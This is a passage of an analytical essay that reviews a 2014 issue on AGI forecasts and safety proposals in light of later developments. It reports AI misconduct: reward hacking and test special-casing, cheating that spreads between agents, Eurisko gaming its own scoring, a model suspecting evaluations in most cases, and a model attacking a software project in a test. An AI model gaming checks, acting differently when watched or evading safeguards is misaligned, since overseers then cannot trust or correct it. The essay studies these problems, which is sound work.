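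Almost nobody had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. In August an internal Claude model had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic wrote that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. In Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, the mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. In October the mathematician Terence Tao expected further progress around 2050. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was still about 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, though many of the site's users do not keep their forecasts up to date.

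So Armstrong and colleagues were right that nobody could date this achievement, even a few weeks ahead. It is harder to say whether the proof took insight. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching deeper than any human could. By his automated count, the proof draws on 12 fields of mathematics, more than any of the four other proofs he mapped, and as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. But Zador is not a mathematician, and Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, sounds less like brute force. Alpöge had been combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding real one. Claude then suggested steps that left him in awe.

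Perhaps a machine that can try and check enough combinations of ideas could solve, by long search, some problems that would otherwise need insight. It would still be hard to forecast when it would solve them. Project managers can estimate a building job because they know roughly how much work it involves, but nobody knew how much searching the Riemann hypothesis would take.

### The issue's own forecasts

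Omohundro expected "very powerful autonomous systems within the next decade or so", which from 2014 means about 2024. A useful check is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often people judge AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. By this measure Omohundro's forecast was a year or two early, which is within the margin implied by "or so". It would have looked much worse if scored at the end of its decade.

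The sociologist Ted Goertzel, Ben Goertzel's father, expected the growing dependence on strong AI to last at least a decade and more likely, in the editorial's paraphrase, 25 years. "Strong AI" here means AI that aims at general ability, whereas Searle used the term for the belief that a suitable program literally has a mind. Goertzel was broadly right. Companies now adapt one general model to coding, medicine or customer service. Single-task systems have also kept producing major results, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. The general models came mainly from large companies' work on neural networks rather than from the designs for a whole artificial mind that much of the 2012 AGI community favoured.

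The editorial also cites a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which technical experts put the probability of high-level machine intelligence above 50% by 2050. It describes this as intelligence surpassing humans in nearly all respects, but the survey used a lower threshold, a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

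None of these dates has arrived, and an early success would be consistent with a forecast of "more than 50% by 2050". The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects in 13 months makes a wait until mid-century look less likely than it did to the experts of 2014, although these projects don't represent most professions, many of which involve physical work.

Müller was more doubtful about the form AI would take. He wrote that arguments from critics such as Dreyfus and Searle, and from newer cognitive science, made full agency an unlikely direction for AI. This may still be correct if full agency requires a body, desires or conscious experience. In the practical sense of agency, the claim now looks wrong, since an agent that completes a freelance project must plan, use tools and correct its mistakes. Müller also remarked, more cautiously, that a superintelligence might have no individuality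 and no goals of its own. That fits better with systems that run in thousands of copies and take their goals from their users.

He also observed that none of the issue's authors used the word "singularity" for the future of AI, and judged the term "pretty much discredited in academic circles". He associated it with techno-optimists who equated intelligence with computing power. But the editorial took seriously the idea behind it, that intelligent machines would speed up the invention of better ones. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most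 informative. Doubling the rate of improvement is also far short of an intelligence explosion, though AI speeding up AI research is the mechanism that "singularity" referred to.

### Emulated brains

Armstrong and colleagues thought whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in detail, was one of the few routes to AI that plausibly needed only sustained work rather than new insights. Its supporters could list the steps (scan a brain, reconstruct its circuits, run the model) and make testable predictions about each. It has nevertheless fallen far behind language models. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Shiu and colleagues used such a map that year to simulate how the fly's brain responds to tastes and touch, and correctly predicted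 some of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. However, their model neurons were very simple, and a wiring diagram alone does not record how a brain changes as it learns.

The ethical questions Sandberg raised would arise early in work on brain emulation, because researchers would begin with animals. Sandberg proposed assuming that an emulation could have any mental property the original has, and treating it accordingly. If an experiment would be cruel to a mouse, researchers should presume that it is cruel to the mouse's emulation. Needless precautions would somewhat inconvenience researchers, but if they wrongly assumed that an emulation couldn't suffer, every copy that anyone ran might suffer. Some precautions would also be easier with software, since researchers could block pain signals without the side effects of a drug.

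An opponent who agrees with Searle would reply that a simulated mouse doesn't feel pain, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet. Sandberg's rule only requires people to admit that this view might be wrong, not to refute it.

The debate has since moved to language models, where the rule gives little guidance because there is no original animal to compare them with. They learn from human writing, so they can describe pain fluently whether or not they feel any. People will attribute feelings to them anyway. Armstrong and colleagues drew this prediction from Kurzweil's fiction and considered it solid because users had already attributed feelings to a simple chatbot in the 1960s. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies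 should start assessing them. In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution for the models' own welfare, though it said it was highly uncertain about their moral status. In the editorial, Müller had raised the possibility that having real goals requires the ability to feel pleasure and pain, in which case people must treat an AI agent with real goals ethically.

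## Proposals for making general AI safe, and the objections to them

Six of the nine papers dealt with how to make a general AI safe. Omohundro, Ben Goertzel, Kornai, and Potapov and Rodionov each proposed a method, while Yampolskiy and Brundage mostly explained why the available methods would fall short. Omohundro's proposal has had the largest following, and a British government agency now funds work that developed from it.

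### Proof

In Omohundro's Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, people would begin with weak AI systems and prove mathematically that they were safe. Those systems would help to model human values and construct safety proofs for stronger, less limited successors, which would do the same in turn. Omohundro based the strategy on the wooden frames that ancient builders used to hold up a stone arch until it was complete.

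Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, suggests starting with proofs of modest properties: that a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions, and never improves itself in a way that removes these limits. Engineers would write a formal model of the computer and the program, then prove that the program can never break these rules within that model. A chess robot under such limits might still have a use for more computers, but it would be unable to get them.

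Omohundro himself recognized the main weakness of relying on proofs, which is that a theorem about a system is only as reliable as the model it assumes. A system with a reason to break its limits would look for places where the model is wrong. In one of his examples, researchers showed that a virtual machine (software that acts as a separate computer) could extract a secret key from another one on the same hardware through the processor's cache. A valid proof that the two were separate could have missed this if its model left out the cache. Omohundro therefore wanted systems that also "want" to obey their limits. His plan thus depends partly on giving a machine the right goals, a problem that proof had seemed to avoid.

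Ten years later Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made a much larger proposal, under which powerful chips would not run any program that lacked a proof that it met a specification. It would not matter who had written the proof, because checking it takes little computation and even a superintelligence cannot prove a falsehood. Terrorists trying to release an engineered virus would need a safety proof at every stage, from the AI that designs the virus to the DNA synthesiser and the drones. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to keep control of the specifications. They also expected that most deployed programs would not be neural networks, which looked too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as code that a computer could check.

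Both men also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss things. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The framework's definition now includes Omohundro's caveat that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model.

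Critics concentrated on that gap between model and world. Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to make sure that bugs in the lander's code would not cause a failure, but this could not rule out a short circuit or a failed landing. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission. Dickson also argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, while the leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The virus example is less convincing because, as a commenter on the post objected, the proposals included narrower aims, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make the pathogens on a given list. Proving this would not require simulating a body,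 but the synthesiser would offer no protection against pathogens missing from the list.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing the idea since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI, at first under Dalrymple. The programme set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Neither aim has survived in its original form. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped funding specialised AI for the programme because he expected ordinary frontier models to have most of the necessary skills soon. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Ammann, reports that £18 million went to proof tools instead and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which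 ends in 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity, where formal verification has already had some success. In a US military project, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. The most direct descendant of the scaffolding strategy therefore now focuses much more on protecting other systems from attackers who use AI than on containing the AI itself.

Proofs have become much easier to produce since 2014. Kornai's example of the state of the art that year was a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem in algebra, which took 15 people, many of them part-time, six years and ran to about 170,000 lines. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is about 100 times as long. AI now also helps with writing verified code and proving it correct, the steps that Tegmark and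 Omohundro considered really hard in 2023. Proofs are a good training target because they must cover every case, whereas a program can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases tested.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help people decide what to prove. Suppose somebody asks for a verified sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is valid. The mistake is easy to fix for sorting, but nobody has a comparable specification for "don't harm people". Ammann accepts that as proofs scale up, trust ends up depending on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit.

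The most capable AI systems are still neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified tools but argues that using them instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. If that is right, the competitive pressure that Omohundro blamed for dangerous machines would also discourage the use of his remedy.

### Wireheading and reward hacking

The term wireheading goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centre of their brains and ignored food and water. Yampolskiy found only two cases in machines, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. One night it changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. Another time, a rule emerged that searched for highly rated rules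 and listed itself as one of their proposers, which earned it a high rating too.

Lenat's solution was to put the scoring code where Eurisko could not edit it. Yampolskiy thought this would work for machines below human level, but that a superintelligent one could hack the protection or get somebody else to remove it. He found problems with the alternatives as well:

| Remedy | Weak point |
|---|---|
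| Reset the reward function after a short time | The agent can change it again |
| Make the agent indifferent to changes in its goals | It can get around this indirectly or through other agents |
| Let competition eliminate wireheading machines | A single dominant machine has no competitors |
| Let the agent learn its reward function | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Tie the goal to the real world and not to a proxy | It is not obvious how to do this |

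Many researchers believed that a sufficiently advanced agent would need no safeguard against tampering with its own measure of success. In Omohundro's example, a chess machine would foresee that increasing its counter of games won does not win any games, so it would leave the counter alone. Yampolskiy replied that no agent can perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. At 99% accuracy, one such decision in 100 is wrong, and a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second.

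The objection is fair, but the arithmetic exaggerates the problem. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each decision about changing itself right would have a 37% chance of getting 100 independent decisions all right. However, very few of its trillions of decisions would concern its own goals, and it could refuse any change it did not understand, since wrongly refusing a harmless change does little damage.

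Later theorists worked on the last two remedies in the table. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, defends agents whose goals refer to their model of the world and not directly to what they perceive. Such an agent needs an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that uses rewards as evidence about what is valuable. They added a constraint based on the agent's own beliefs so that designers would not have to list every forbidden kind of tampering.

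These designs require engineers to specify what the agent maximises. Nobody does that for a language model, and the common problem in current models is reward hacking, which is related to wireheading but milder. A coding agent that writes special cases to pass its tests is exploiting a bad measure of success without tampering with its reward mechanism. After training, the agent may not be receiving any reward, so it is probably repeating habits that training reinforced.

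Cheating can spread from one AI agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

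Yampolskiy was fairly hopeful about groups of machines. He thought a network of connected machines might limit wireheading among its members, because an unaffected machine could notice it in the others and correct it. Vaid's agents were not wireheading in Yampolskiy's sense, and nobody had designed them to supervise each other, but the result still counts against expecting peer supervision to arise by itself.

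Yampolskiy also worried that machines might obey orders too literally. A machine told to make everyone happy might surgically fix permanent smiles on people's faces. To prevent such misreadings, he suggested developing an unambiguous language for giving orders. This part has aged badly, because language models usually understand what a vague request means, and a more precise language would not stop a model from cheating if training had rewarded it.

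### Fixed goals and learned values

Ben Goertzel's GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture) puts a learning program inside a fixed outer structure, which lets a new version of the program take over only if tests predict that it will serve the original goal better. This safeguard depends on the predictions being accurate. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Goertzel very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI would never stray far from its initial goal. His only exception is an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computation.

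The design had little visible influence, but companies do something similar when they test a new model before it replaces an old one, although people make the decision. Companies also face the difficulty, described by Dalrymple and colleagues, that a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Keeping the first goal fixed is desirable only if the designers got that goal right.

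Potapov and Rodionov wanted machines to learn values from "mature" agents such as humans. Value learning turned out to be a good general direction. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) ranked it among the most promising long-term approaches, and companies now use a version of it when they train models on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the company trains the model to give answers that the second network scores highly.

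Training on human feedback, like the 2014 proposal, takes values from people's judgements rather than from a programmer's rules. But it turns the feedback into a reward for the model to maximise, whereas Potapov and Rodionov wanted rewards to become less important. A model trained this way can learn to please the raters without sharing their values. The model also doesn't choose its teachers, because the company hires the raters or uses another model as the judge. The company therefore has to decide who counts as mature.

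### Kornai's moral theorem

Kornai wanted a restraint that would hold however clever the machine became. He hoped for a moral theorem as binding as the proof that no one can square the circle with ruler and compass. He argued that no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. Taking mass extinctions, about one every 100 million years, as the background risk, he calculated that a machine running at the physical speed limit could be allowed at most one error in 10⁶⁴ operations. His estimate of operations per year seems to be about 100,000 times too high. Even after correcting for that, the required reliability far exceeds the precision of the best physical measurements, which is about 12 digits.

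For the theorem he turned to an argument that the philosopher Alan Gewirth published in 1978, addressed to any agent that acts for purposes and can reason. In Kornai's outline, slightly simplified, it runs:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own definition of good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.
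5. I have a right to them.
6. Other purposive agents have a right to theirs.
7. Every purposive agent has this right.

The result is the principle of generic consistency, which requires an agent to act in accord with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. If Gewirth is right, even an agent that did not start out kind would contradict itself by rejecting the principle.

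The step from 4 to 5 looks weakest. A chess robot needs electricity, but it doesn't have to think that anybody has a duty to supply it. If it claims no right for itself, it has none to extend to others. Gewirth had answers to objections like this, and philosophers have argued about them for decades.

Kornai asked for a formal proof, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller supplied one in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019). They encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, which confirmed that the conclusion follows from their version of the premises. This is an advance on a 380-page book that few people can check. However, a computer cannot confirm that the premises are true, so a sceptic about rights can now identify which premise to reject but has no new reason to accept it.

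Even a sound proof would not stop a machine from violating a moral principle. The machine would be inconsistent but might still succeed, whereas any attempt to square the circle must fail. Kornai acknowledged this, remarking that people live with such contradictions whenever they eat cheesecake against their better judgement. He hoped for a further theorem showing that machines whose logic yields the principle would have an evolutionary advantage over others, but called these ideas speculative. The machine would also have to recognise humans as purposive agents, and it might not, just as people do not recognise goldfish as such. Current models already show a gap between judgement and action. In a UK government test in July 2026, a Claude model attacked a real software project, though when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

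Müller and Michael Cannon later made a different argument against the orthogonality thesis in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argued that the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, and general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. But the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They concluded that the two claims cannot be combined to support the case for existential risk.

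Olle Häggström, a mathematician, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a machine able to reflect on its goals may still keep them. This seems right. A chess robot could write an excellent essay on why chess is unimportant and then go back to playing, because its existing goal would still determine what it does next. Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection tends to change goals for the better, and showing that a machine can reflect is not enough.

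Häggström does accept exceptions to the strong form of the thesis. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that a machine might change its goals to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively. For example, a machine will get better deals if others can see that it values keeping its word. But it would make such a change to serve its old goals, and making its threats more credible would not make anyone else better off.

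### Machine ethics

Brundage argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* that building ethics into machines may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He also argued that even a full technical solution would not be enough to ensure good outcomes for society.

Philosophers have since strengthened the first claim. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, distinguish machines that behave acceptably from machines that can reason about ethics. A cash machine that does not defraud its users behaves acceptably without any moral reasoning. They add that no account of acceptable behaviour will satisfy everyone. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a moral machine need not be a safe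 one. A machine that maximises overall welfare might sacrifice many human test subjects for a larger benefit, and D'Alessandro argues that a machine following moral duties need not be especially safe either. People also could not be sure that they had built a moral machine. They would have to choose the right rules and instil them successfully, and the machine would have to apply those rules correctly and approximate them well in hard cases. If people were 90% confident that each of these four conditions was met, and the conditions were independent, their overall confidence would be only 66%.

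The results of training experiments so far are consistent with Brundage's argument. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma, the training reduced a model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. Teaching a model ethics can therefore work better than drilling it on examples, which many sceptics of machine ethics would not have expected.

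It is still far from a guarantee. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Brundage was therefore right about the limit, but partly for a different reason. He stressed that ethics is difficult and that the right answer is hard to compute, while current developers also struggle to get a model to apply what it has learned in unfamiliar situations.

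The claim about society is harder to test, because nobody has solved machine ethics. Legislators have started regulating AI without a solution. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws put duties on companies but don't regulate their models' moral reasoning. That fits Brundage's view, since making one company's model safe doesn't make a competitor's model safe. But the laws are weak evidence for his view, because legislators would probably regulate such a powerful industry even if its machines were perfectly ethical.
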